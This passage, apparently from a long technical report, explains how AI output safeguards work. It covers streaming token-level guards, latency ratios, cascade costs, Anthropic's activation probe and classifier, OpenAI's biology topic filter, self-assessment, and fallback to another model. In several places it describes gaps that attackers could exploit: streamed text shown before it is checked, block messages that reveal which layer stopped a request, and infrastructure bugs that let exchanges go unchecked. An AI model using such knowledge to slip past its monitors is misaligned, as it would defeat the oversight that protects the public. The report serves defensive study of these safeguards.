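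This matters because some guards do flag that early. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 based its decisions mostly on the request, as the previous section described. In a later intermediate version, Lenin and colleagues found that 37% of false positives came within the first three tokens of the response, when there was hardly any response to assess.

### Judging every token

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard that checks every token of a response. It receives the user's request at the same time as the assistant does. One part of the guard classifies the request, and the surrounding system can end the conversation there. Another part classifies each token as safe, unsafe or controversial as soon as the assistant produces it. To avoid stopping a response because of one odd verdict, the guard counts a response as unsafe only after two unsafe verdicts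 in a row.

Checking a response token by token is somewhat less accurate than checking it whole. In the previous section's table, the token-level version scored 2.6 points below the version of the same size that judges complete responses. Yu and colleagues, who developed SentGuard, argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable verdicts. In their tests, the 8-billion-parameter token-level version caught 53% of the harmful WildGuardTest responses within two sentences, while SentGuard caught 89%. Both wrongly flagged about the same number of harmless responses. However, Yu and colleagues were testing their own guard, and the two guards use different definitions of harm.

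Qwen3Guard's developers, like HaloGuard's, had to find the point where each harmful training response becomes harmful. According to Lenin and colleagues, they had models write several continuations of each opening of a harmful response and scored those with another guard. They then chose the earliest opening whose continuations were mostly unsafe, and a language model confirmed the choice.

### Predicting where a response is heading

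Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, propose a guard called StreamGuard that estimates how harmful the rest of the response is likely to be. For a request x and the first t tokens of a response, the target is the average harmfulness of the ways the response could continue:

V(x, t) = average of O(x, first t tokens + continuation)

O is a judge, here Qwen3Guard, that gives a completed response a score between 0 and 1. Averaging over every possible continuation is impossible, so the training target for each opening is the average score of 16 sampled continuations, four from each of four language models. If 12 continuations score 0.9 and four score 0.1, the target is (12 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1)/16 = 0.7. StreamGuard learns to predict this number from the opening alone, so it doesn't need to generate continuations when it is in use.

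StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard both get their training labels by sampling continuations, which makes them more similar than the contrast between predicting and reacting suggests. Qwen3Guard uses the results to mark a single point where the response changes from safe to unsafe, whereas StreamGuard averages them, so it can give an ambiguous opening an intermediate score.

Kavumba and colleagues tested whether guards stopped harmful responses on time, using 813 responses, each marked with the sentence where the harm begins. They counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. They also tried training on the highest or the lowest of the sampled scores instead of the average. The last column shows how often each guard flagged harmless XSTest responses to requests that only sound dangerous.

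| Guard (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, stricter setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

StreamGuard misses fewer harmful responses than Qwen3Guard without flagging more harmless ones. Training on the highest score makes StreamGuard stop responses earlier but flag more harmless ones, while training on the lowest does the reverse. The test is weak evidence about responses that turn harmful late, because the sentence marked as harmful is the first one in 91% of cases. It also counts the guard as on time if it waits until the harmful sentence is complete, by which point a user who sees text immediately has read it.

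A forecast also depends on which models write the sampled continuations. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of the harmful responses on time when a small Llama model wrote all the continuations, but only 85.9% when a small Qwen model wrote them. Both models may write differently from the model the guard is supposed to protect, especially if a jailbreak has changed how that model answers.

Whether forecasting harm is a good idea seems to depend on when the user sees the text. Anthropic trained its probe to keep scores low for harmless openings, whereas StreamGuard is supposed to give a harmless opening a high score if it usually leads to harm. If the system releases only sentences it has checked, it can withhold a harmful sentence once it is written. Stopping earlier gains little and would wrongly end some responses, which might be roughly three in ten of those with a forecast of 0.7. If text goes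 straight to the screen, only a forecast can stop the response before the harmful sentence appears.

### Whether the guard can keep up

A guard that checks every token has to work about as fast as the model writes. Kavumba and colleagues express this as a ratio,

ρ = r/g

where r is the time the guard takes for one decision and g is the time the model takes to write one token. If ρ is below 1, the verdict on a token arrives before the next token does. Otherwise the number of extra tokens the user sees is about

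L = max(0, ⌈ρ⌉ − 1)

where ⌈ρ⌉ means ρ rounded up to a whole number. A guard with a ratio of 2.5 would let through two more tokens.

On Nvidia H100 processors, the largest guard tested took 9.5 milliseconds per decision, and smaller guards took as little as 2.4 milliseconds. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters wrote a token every 9.8 milliseconds, so the ratio of the largest guard's decision time to the model's time per token was 0.97, which leaves almost no margin. The 70-billion-parameter Llama took 99.2 milliseconds per token, for a ratio of 0.10. A large model is therefore easier to check as it writes than a small one. But the ratio only covers the time to compute a verdict, so a guard with a ratio of 0.1 still stops a response late if it needs 30 tokens of harmful text to detect the harm.

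Published checking speeds can be misleading. Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0 takes 0.37 milliseconds per token, a figure they get by checking 64 responses together in steps of 23.7 milliseconds and dividing by 64. This is the right figure for estimating how much hardware a company needs, but each response still gets only one verdict every 23.7 milliseconds. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces one every 20 milliseconds, so each check takes about 1.2 times as long as writing a token.

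At that ratio, the formula gives one extra token, but it assumes the guard can always start on the newest token. A guard that reads tokens one at a time falls further behind as it goes, and would be about 25 tokens late by the end of a 160-token response. It can avoid this by reading several tokens in one step. Lenin and colleagues also expect further software optimisation would make single steps much faster.

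### Stopping harmful answers early, and what it costs

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, describes ResponseGuard, which works on answers about images as well as text. It runs once at the end of each sentence and reads the request, any image and the answer so far. A model with 2 billion parameters turns all this into one list of numbers, h, and the guard compares h with six lists that it learned in training, two representing safe answers and four representing harmful ones. For each group c, containing K lists r₁ to r_K, it computes

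z(c) = log[(1/K) × Σₖ e^(cos(h, rₖ)/0.2)]

where cos measures how similar two lists are, from −1 to 1. The logistic function, which Anthropic's probe also uses, then turns the difference z(harmful) − z(safe) into a probability of harm, p.

In an invented example, h has a similarity of 0.5 to every harmful list and 0.2 to every safe one. Then z(harmful) is 2.5, z(safe) is 1.0 and p is 0.82. With several harmful lists, the guard can represent different kinds of harm without separate labels for them.

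With a threshold of 0.5, ResponseGuard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. The median stop came 7% of the way into the answer. But it interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers too. If the same rates held for 10,000 answers of which 100 were harmful, it would stop 95 harmful answers and about 2,800 harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.56, it still caught 94.3% of harmful answers. Na says the 0.5 threshold was chosen for early interception, and cautions against reading the benchmark numbers as rates for a deployed system. Still, a company would probably need a much higher threshold for ordinary chat, and would catch less harm or catch it later.

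Seven per cent of a 160-token answer is about 11 tokens, which means many of these stops come after the first sentence. Na's explanation is that the first sentence or two of a harmful answer determine its content. The guard may also be reacting to the request, as the early HaloGuard did, which would help explain why it interrupts so many harmless answers. A test with paired responses to the same request, like the one Lenin and colleagues ran, could distinguish between the two explanations.

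Having the guard decide only the clear cases can reduce these errors. When it referred the half of cases it was least sure about to another judge, its error rate was 5.5% on the cases it kept, compared with 17.2% on all cases. This implies an error rate of about 29% on the referred half, so the guard's confidence helps predict where it will be wrong. But half of all cases is a lot to refer, and in a stream the system would have to either hold the current sentence until the second verdict arrived or show it unchecked.

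### Why not let the guard reason first?

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Na timed one of them, the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL, which wrote about 238 tokens per verdict and took 10.12 seconds. ResponseGuard took 67.6 milliseconds on the same type of processor.

Each sentence of the 160-token response takes 0.2 seconds to write, and the reasoning guard takes 10.12 seconds to check it. Δ is therefore 10.12 − 0.2 = 9.92 seconds, and the formula for checking alongside gives a total of 3.2 + 15 × 9.92 + 10.12 = 162 seconds. With ResponseGuard, the total is 3.27 seconds. An image adds 88 milliseconds to each ResponseGuard check, but the check still takes less time than writing a sentence. The reasoning guard would have to be about 50 times faster to check a sentence in the time it takes to write one.

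The reasoning guard's extra time doesn't seem to improve its verdicts on responses. Its F1 was 76.6, while ResponseGuard's was 77.3. When Na had the reasoning guard write its reasoning again for the same text, the verdict changed in only 2.5% of cases, which suggests that the reasoning often has little influence on the verdict. The guard's scores were also nearly all at 0 or 1, so moving the threshold gives a developer little control. When Na set the guard to flag only 1% of harmless cases, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

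These results come from one reasoning guard, and the two guards use different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The reasoning guard did better on requests, scoring 78.7 to the fast guard's 75.9. Na therefore suggests using reasoning on requests whose intent is unclear and a fast guard on the response. This also fits the timing, since the system checks the request only once.

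### What cloud services offer

Companies that rent out models through the cloud let developers choose between these timings. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous and an asynchronous mode for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several companies. In synchronous mode, the default, the service holds one or more pieces of the response and checks them before sending them on. AWS says this delays the response somewhat but gives better accuracy.

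AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of one check every 50 characters for Bedrock agents. That is about 12 tokens, at roughly four characters per token, so the pieces are close in size to SentGuard's. However, they can end in the middle of a sentence or even a word. In AWS's example, where the interval is three characters, the first piece of "Hello" is "Hel". A developer can choose a longer interval, which reduces the number of checks but makes the text arrive in larger blocks.

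Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service has an asynchronous filter, which sends text to the user immediately instead of holding it for a check. Microsoft's announcement of the feature acknowledged a trade-off between speed and safety. Developers have complained about the delay that this avoids. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a software toolkit, describes Azure responses arriving slowly and in big chunks, and says that some users recommend switching to the asynchronous filter. A developer who switches may see it as a performance fix, but it also means users can see text before the filter has checked it.

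How much users can see depends on how late the filter is. According to an unofficial copy of Microsoft's documentation, the signal to stop comes within about 1,000 characters of the violating text. That is about 250 tokens, or five seconds of writing at 50 tokens a second, so a typical 160-token response could be over before the signal arrives. This is an upper limit, and the filter may usually be much faster. According to the same copy, the customer still pays for the tokens the model wrote before the filter stopped it. Text that the filter flags as copyrighted after it is shown may fall outside Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, which protects customers against copyright claims.

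### Taking back what the user has seen

If a check flags a response after some of it has been shown, the chat page can delete the text already on the screen and put a notice in its place, as well as stopping the response. This keeps the text out of the saved conversation, so anyone who opens the conversation later won't see it, but the user may already have read or copied it. Yu and colleagues treat released text as something the system can't withdraw.

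Deletion is even less reliable when the response goes to another company's software. The model provider can signal that the filter has stopped the response, but the partial answer stays on the screen unless the other company's developers have written code to remove it.

For the most severe harms, Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text before showing it. If the system stays 50 tokens behind a model that generates 50 tokens a second, the user waits one extra second for the first words, and then the text flows at normal speed. The guard can then flag harmful text up to 50 tokens after it begins without the user seeing any of it.

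## How can every response be checked at low cost?

A guard uses computation even when the user notices no delay. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A year later, Anthropic had a system that still checked every exchange but added only about 1%.

### What a second model costs

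A language model puts every token through all its layers, whether it is writing the token or only reading it. Manohararajah and Thangarasa count the multiplications this takes for each token:

P + 2 × n × h × d × L

P is the number of weights the model uses per token, n is the number of layers, and L is the length of the conversation so far in tokens. Each layer has h attention heads, which relate the current token to earlier ones, and each head uses lists of d numbers. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, P is about 1.72 billion. When the conversation reaches about 16,000 tokens, the rest of the formula adds 1.88 billion, so each token takes more than twice as much computation as at the start.

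In short conversations P dominates, and the cost of a guard depends mostly on its size relative to the model it checks. If a model with 100 billion parameters writes the answer and a guard with 24 billion reads every token of the exchange, the guard adds roughly 24% to the cost. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but an increase of about 23.7% would be expected from classifiers a quarter the size of the main model. The true size ratio could be different, because hardware processes text more efficiently when a model reads it in bulk than when it writes token by token.

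An exchange classifier saves computation by storing its intermediate results for the tokens it has already read, in a key-value cache, and processing only the new tokens at each check. Suppose a request has 1,000 tokens, the response has 160, and the classifier checks the response every ten tokens. With the cache, it processes 1,160 tokens in total. Without it, the classifier would have to reread everything at each check and process 17,360.

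Using a smaller guard saves less energy and time than its size suggests. Manohararajah and Thangarasa ran Qwen3-1.7B on an Nvidia B300, a data-centre processor, and found that arithmetic accounted for less than 0.3% of the energy it used. Most of the rest went on fetching weights and stored results from memory, and on software overhead that takes more than a millisecond per token however small the model is. Serving 16 users at once instead of one cut the energy per token by about two thirds, but each user waited three times as long for a token. Manohararajah and Thangarasa have designed a chip for small models of this kind and estimate that it would return a guard's verdict within a millisecond, but nobody has built it yet.

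### Running the expensive check on less traffic

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and an expensive check only on what the cheap one flags. If the cheap check costs a fraction r of the expensive one and passes on a fraction p of the traffic, the cost relative to running the expensive check on everything is

r + p

In the first cascade that Anthropic tested with red-teamers, the cheap check cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The cascade therefore cost about 43% as much as running the expensive check on all traffic (0.333 + 0.10 = 0.433), and the cheap check accounted for about 77% of that cost (0.333/0.433).

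The expensive check runs on only a tenth of the traffic, but the total cost falls by little more than half. If the cheap check sent 1% of the traffic to the expensive check instead of 10%, the total would still be 0.343 of the cost of using the expensive check on everything. Making the cheap check ten times cheaper while still sending on 10% would reduce the total to 0.133. If the cheap check sent on more than two thirds of the traffic, the cascade would cost more than the expensive check alone.

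The first check, which uses little compute, can flag harmless text freely because its flags don't block anything. They only send the exchange to a second check that uses more. Out of a million harmless exchanges, the first check flags 100,000. If the second check then flags 0.5% of those, the system blocks 500 harmless responses, or 0.05% of the million. If the first check made the final decision, the system would block all 100,000.

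In an earlier study of multi-stage classifiers, Anthropic described using a low-compute filter to remove inputs that are almost certainly safe, which is easier than identifying harmful ones. Most traffic is about topics such as cooking, spreadsheets or holiday plans, and a weak classifier can clear it with confidence. It can leave harder inputs, such as a question about toxicology, to a later stage.

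The cascade misses every harmful response that the first check lets through, because the second check never runs on it. If the first check catches 98% of harmful responses and the second catches 95% of the ones it receives, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%. If the first check catches only 80%, the cascade can't catch more than 80%, however good the second check is.

For this reason, Anthropic set the two thresholds differently. It made the first check, which uses less compute, sensitive enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal red-teaming data, and accepted that this would also send a lot of ordinary traffic to the second check. It set the second check to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations when used alone, because that check determines which responses users don't receive.

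### How Anthropic reduced the cost

Anthropic compared four systems, counting the computation used by its version of the original design as 100.

| System | What does the checking | Relative computation | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude 3.5 Haiku on requests, a smaller model on responses | 100 | None |
| Exchange classifier | Claude 3.5 Haiku on the whole exchange | 150 | None |
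| Two-stage cascade | A small model, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | About 10% |
| Final system | A probe, then a classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | About 5.5% |

Almost all of the exchange classifier's extra compute probably went to the responses, which a larger model now checked. The classifier for requests was built on the same model as before.

Switching to the cascade then reduced compute by a factor of 5.4, from 150 to 27.8. Most of this came from the newer, more compute-intensive classifier and improvements to the software that runs it, which together cut compute to a third of what the old exchange classifier used, from 150 to 50. On these numbers, splitting the work between two classifiers saved a further factor of about 1.8. The r + p formula predicts a larger saving, to 50 × 0.433 = 21.7 rather than the 27.8 Anthropic reports. Rounding in the published figures may explain some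 of the gap.

Replacing the small model with an activation probe made a much bigger difference. The small model accounted for 77% of the 27.8, or 21.4, and the expensive classifier for the other 6.4. The probe removes almost all of the 21.4. It also sent 5.5% of traffic to the expensive classifier instead of 10%, which reduces the 6.4 to 6.4 × 0.55 = 3.5, the figure in the table.

The probe is so cheap because the main model has already computed the activations in order to write its response. Anthropic gives the example of a probe on a model with 46 layers, each producing 4,096 activations per token. Multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results takes

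2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe also takes little compute, which matters because every new model needs its own. Anthropic used about a quarter of its training exchanges and found that adding more didn't help. Storing and loading the activations took longer than recomputing them, so Anthropic recomputed them during training and tried several versions of the probe on them at the same time.

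### Combining the probe and the classifier

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores, each of which is positive when harm looks more likely than not:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

In this invented example, the system blocks a response when the final score is above 0. A student asks how nerve agents affect the body and gets a textbook-level answer. The probe gives the answer 2 and the classifier gives it −5, so the final score is 1.10 − 2.25 = −1.15 and the answer passes. Another user gets the model to write weapon instructions in disguised wording. The probe gives this response 4 and the classifier gives it −1, so the final score is 2.20 − 0.45 = 1.75 and the system blocks it, although the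 classifier alone would have let it through.

Here the probe has slightly more than half the weight in the final decision, whereas many cascades leave that decision to the check that uses more compute. This weighting makes sense if the probe and the other check make different mistakes, and Anthropic's comparison of their rankings, described earlier, suggests that they do.

This is probably because the probe and the text classifier have different information. To answer a disguised request, the main model has to work out what it means, and some of that meaning should be present in the activations the probe reads. The text classifier is a smaller model that has to interpret the wording itself and may fail. But the probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, while the classifier can process the text through many layers. This could be why the probe flags harmless science more often,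 since small details may separate an explanation from a usable recipe.

The training data probably doesn't explain the difference, because both learned from the same kind of generated exchanges. The probe's labels came from a larger classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. This classifier gave each exchange a graded score rather than a plain "harmful" or "harmless", but the probe performed about as well when Anthropic trained it on the plain labels. Anthropic also argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal states, which would make the probe a useful complement to a classifier that reads text.

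Anthropic measured the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real conversations but didn't act on the scores. The probe flagged about 5.5% of the traffic for further checking, and the combined score would have blocked 0.05%, so the system cleared about 99% of what the probe flagged. If the probe had been used alone at that threshold, roughly one exchange in 18 would have ended in a refusal.

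In a separate test on stored attacks, a cascade of this type beat the Haiku classifier at one hundredth of the cost. Nearly all of the cost comes from the classifier, so the cascade must have passed on only about 1% of exchanges. At 5.5%, the saving is about 18-fold. The rate may be higher because Anthropic chose a more sensitive threshold for live use, or because real traffic contains more borderline science than the test did. The 18-fold figure is the better estimate of what a company would save in practice.

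The extra parts of a cascade also need testing. During development, Anthropic found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could work as jailbreaks. For example, an exchange that got lost between the probe and the classifier would go unchecked, no matter how accurate both were. Anthropic recommends testing the whole system as well as each classifier. By June 2026 the company had deployed its upgraded system, according to Understanding AI.

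### How 3.5 becomes about 1%

Anthropic's table of results gives the final system's "relative compute overhead" as 3.5%, which is easy to misread as 3.5% of the cost of running Claude. It is 3.5% of the cost of the original checks. If those checks added 23.7%, the final system adds

0.035 × 23.7% = 0.83%

This is close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic gives for the system on Claude Opus 4 traffic. By the same conversion, the exchange classifier would have added about 36% and the two-stage cascade about 6.6%.

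These conversions are approximate because Anthropic ran its four systems with three different Claude models, and the same classifier adds a larger percentage to the cost of a small model than to the cost of a large one. If the main model were the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, running a Haiku-sized classifier on 5.5% of exchanges would add around 5.5% to the cost. That is still much less than 23.7%, but a company that mostly serves small models shouldn't expect an overhead as low as 1%.

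### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also uses a two-stage check for biology, but its first stage, which takes little compute, looks for something different. The company described the check in July 2025 in the system card (a report on a model's tests and safeguards) for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks. This agent was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in biology, meaning it might help a novice cause severe biological harm.

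A fast topic classifier first checks whether the text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, decides whether the user may see the response. OpenAI described the same arrangement in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5. Anthropic contrasts this with its own cascade, whose first stage looks for attempted jailbreaks instead of a topic.

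Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harm. The topic classifier doesn't have to distinguish dangerous laboratory methods from safe ones, so OpenAI can change its rules on biology without retraining it. But it passes on every biology student's homework along with the rare dangerous request, so in the r + p formula, p can't fall much below the share of traffic that is about biology, however good the classifier is.

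The topic filter makes it practical to use a reasoning model as the judge. In Na's test in the previous section, a reasoning guard took about ten seconds per verdict, which is too slow for checking every response. If 3% of responses were about biology and checking one took half as much computation as writing it, the reasoning model would add 1.5% to the total computation. Only people asking about biology would notice the delay.

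For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported that the monitor caught 84% of the harmful cases in one test set. On two other sets, the model's own training prevented harmful output for 88% and 97% of inputs. If the training stopped 88% of attempts and the monitor independently caught 84% of the rest, 0.12 × 0.16 = 1.9% would get through. The real figure is probably higher, because a request that gets past the model's training is likely to be harder than average for the monitor to catch. The percentages also come from different test sets, so combining them isn't strictly valid.

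OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the model's overall safety approach as similar to that of earlier models in the series, so the biology check was probably still in use. GPT-5.4 Thinking was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity. A topic filter may save less for cybersecurity, because many people use these models for programming, and ordinary work such as fixing a login page can look like a security topic.

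Less information is public about how much computation OpenAI's checks use. *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, says that OpenAI's safety system can take up to 16% of computation. That figure presumably covers more than biology, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's cascade is less efficient than Anthropic's.

### Asking the model after it has answered

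The self-assessment method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026 saves computation in another way, by having the main model judge its own conversation. Although Claude is the largest model involved, it already has the whole conversation in its key-value cache, so it only has to process a short instruction and write a few tokens.

To check a 5,000-token exchange, a separate classifier has to process all 5,000 tokens, while Claude can reuse its cache and might process only 40 more, for the instruction and the verdict. Even if each token takes ten times as much compute on Claude as on the classifier, self-assessment uses the equivalent of 400 classifier tokens, less than a tenth of the classifier's compute. The cache takes up scarce memory on the processor, so the method works best straight after the answer, before the system needs that memory for another user.

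According to Prothom Alo, an assessment uses about ten extra tokens and the method adds less than 2% to total computation. Ten tokens are too few for the one-sentence explanation an assessment can include, so harmless conversations probably get a shorter verdict. Ten tokens would also be 6% of the 160-token response in the previous section's example, so an overhead below 2% suggests that typical Claude exchanges are much longer.

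Before this system, Anthropic's study of low-compute classifiers had already included a version that appended a classification prompt to the main model. One advantage of using the main model as the judge is that the judge improves whenever the company releases a better model, while a separate classifier stays the same until someone retrains it.

Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. Self-assessment flags 78% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones, according to the rates in the first section, so it would flag 780 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 7% of the flags would be correct. Human reviewers can still use this list by starting with the cases Claude gave the highest priority.

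The same error rate would be much too high for blocking. A false positive rate of 1% is 20 times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's final classifier system would have blocked. If answers are streamed, the user has also read the response by the time Claude assesses it. Anthropic could hold each response until the assessment was ready, but has chosen not to. Writing ten more tokens would take only 0.2 seconds at 50 tokens a second, but the user would first have to wait for the whole response. Business Today reports that the assessments stay hidden from users and go to offline review, and the company acknowledges that people who deliberately try to evade the method may succeed.

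Self-assessment may be most useful for finding harms that nobody thought to train a classifier on. Prothom Alo describes a test in which Claude flagged 90% of certain fraud and cyberattack cases even though researchers had removed such examples from the training data. The test implies that Anthropic gives Claude some training for the task instead of relying on the instruction alone. In August 2026, the method uncovered more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse that involved a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities.

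Self-assessment has also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers, according to Zhang and colleagues. It runs on much of Claude's traffic and covers many kinds of harm, while the real-time classifiers described above cover a few narrow fields. When it reveals a new kind of misuse, Anthropic can add examples to the training data for a blocking classifier.

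## What does the user get when a draft fails?

When a draft fails its final check, the system can refuse with a standard message, cut the response off, hand the request to another model, refer the conversation to a person, or act against the user's account. It can also try to repair the draft, which the next section covers. Each action reveals some information about the check to users, including attackers.

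| Action | What the user learns | What an attacker learns | What happens to a long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | The system won't answer, and sometimes why | This wording fails | It stops before the blocked step |
| Stopping mid-response | The same, plus any text already shown | Roughly where the check began to object | It may stop with a step half done |
| Visible fallback | A different model answered | This wording fails | A weaker model continues it |
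| Silent weakening | Nothing | Little, without many tests | It continues, with worse results |
| Human review | Usually nothing at the time | Usually nothing at the time | It continues, because review comes later |
| Account action | The account has a warning or has lost access | The company noticed something, but perhaps not which message | Closing the account stops every task on it |

### Refusals and interrupted responses

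A harmless user who sees only "I can't help with that" doesn't know whether to rephrase the question or give up. Some products suggest what to ask instead. If someone asks Slackbot, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack, to name their most unproductive colleague, it declines and may suggest a different question, according to Slack.

Other companies' software that uses Claude through an API (a software interface) needs a more exact response than a polite sentence. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic returns an empty answer with a category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation. The category also shows that a classifier blocked the request, rather than the model declining it. Developers can use this information to decide what to do next, but attackers can also use it to learn which layer of protection to work on.

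Customers need to plan for these refusals. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide to the model's September 2026 successor, says refusal rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models. A refusal can come partway through a response, and whether the customer pays for the request depends partly on whether output had already started.

An interruption can do more damage than a refusal when the model is acting and not just writing. Suppose a coding assistant is renaming a database column. If the system refuses at the start, nothing changes, but if it stops the assistant between renaming the column and updating the program that reads it, the program breaks. The surrounding software can limit the damage by saving a copy before each step.

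### Fallback to another model

With fallback, the user still gets an answer, but from a different and usually less capable model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's own apps automatically send a flagged request to the most recent Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and show the user which model answered. Through the API, the default is a refusal, but developers can turn on automatic fallback.

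Fallback lets a long task continue, though not always as well. Anthropic tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks that a model carries out through a command line. Fable 5 was blocked in 20.9% of its attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3% overall, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone.

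If the blocked attempts had gone as well as Opus 4.8's average and the others as well as Mythos 5's, Fable would have scored

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%

The missing 2.6 points could be due to chance, or the blocked tasks may have been harder than average. Switching models may also hurt performance, since Opus 4.8 has to continue from a plan another model made.

Changing models also costs money in a long conversation, because the new model can't reuse the old one's cache. At the prices Anthropic used for one coding benchmark, writing text to the cache cost 1.25 times the normal input rate and reading it cost 0.1 times, so the stored conversation would cost 12.5 times as much on the turn when the model changes. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund that removes this extra cost when a developer retries a refused Fable request on another model.

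### When fallback reduces risk

A refusal gives an attacker no help from any model, whereas fallback gives them whatever the second model can and will provide. If s is the chance that the second model is able to do a harmful task, and b is the chance that its own safeguards stop it, the attacker's chance of success after fallback is

s × (1 − b)

Suppose the main model could do a dangerous task 60% of the time. If the system falls back to an unprotected second model that succeeds 50% of the time, the attacker's chance of success barely falls. If the second model succeeds only 10% of the time, the attacker's chance drops to 10%. It drops to 5% if the second model succeeds 50% of the time but has safeguards that stop nine in ten attempts. So the second model needs to lack the dangerous ability or have adequate safeguards of its own.

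For hacking, Opus 4.8 meets the first condition reasonably well. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far ahead of it on developing exploits, which are ways to take advantage of software flaws. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on hacking tests with fallback switched off, the classifiers prevented any progress. With fallback on, Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8. An attacker therefore gets more help than a refusal would give, but could have got the same help by choosing Opus 4.8 in the first place, unless Fable had already done the difficult part of the task before the switch.

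The gap may be smaller in biology. On the harder questions in BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. These scores only hint that fallback removes less ability in biology, because the benchmark doesn't measure the ability to make weapons. For the most dangerous requests, the second condition matters more. Anthropic's weapons classifiers also cover its other recent frontier models, so they should check a request for mustard gas instructions again after fallback.

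Switching to a fallback model can also become less protective when the company upgrades that model. Anthropic's apps use the most recent Opus, and each new Opus is likely to be more capable. By September 2026, the approved fallback models for Fable 5.1 included Opus 5, according to Anthropic. Opus 5 has its own approved fallback, Opus 4.8, for requests it refuses. Mythos 5.1 still substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the hacking tests Anthropic reported, so the switch to Opus 5 removed a lot of hacking ability. The company needs to repeat this comparison whenever either model changes.

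### Human review and action against accounts

Companies use "escalation" both for passing a draft to another automatic check and for referring it to a person. Anthropic's probe escalates to a larger classifier, and OpenAI's topic filter escalates to a reasoning model. These second checks are automatic, so they can finish before the user sees the response. Human review takes longer because someone has to open the conversation, read it and decide what to do.

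Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and flags 0.05% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's final classifier system would have blocked traffic. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 5,000 flagged exchanges, they would need 417 hours, or the full working day of 52 people. Even if a reviewer were always free, each affected user would wait five minutes for a response. That might be acceptable for an overnight task, but not for a chat.

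Human review therefore usually happens after the system has acted. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests and partly to identify false positives. It logs all human access to the data and almost always deletes the data after 30 days. Business customers have to accept the retention to use either model.

Users can also report a mistake by clicking thumbs-down on a fallback response in the Claude app or by submitting an appeal form for API requests. Anthropic uses these reports to tune its classifiers, so a report probably helps later users more than the person who submitted it.

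Acting against an account requires stronger evidence than blocking a response, because a mistake harms the user much more. If a check wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges and the errors are independent, someone with 2,000 harmless exchanges in a year has a 63% chance (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰) of being flagged at least once. Closing accounts after a single flag would eventually remove most heavy users.

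Banning an account does little to stop people who can get another one. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, describes terms of service and bans on individual accounts as almost useless against foreign adversaries. Information about an account can also justify looser checks. Anthropic planned to let vetted biology researchers use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards, while keeping its hacking safeguards in place.

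### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch post listed three areas in which flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 and the user would see a notice: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities).

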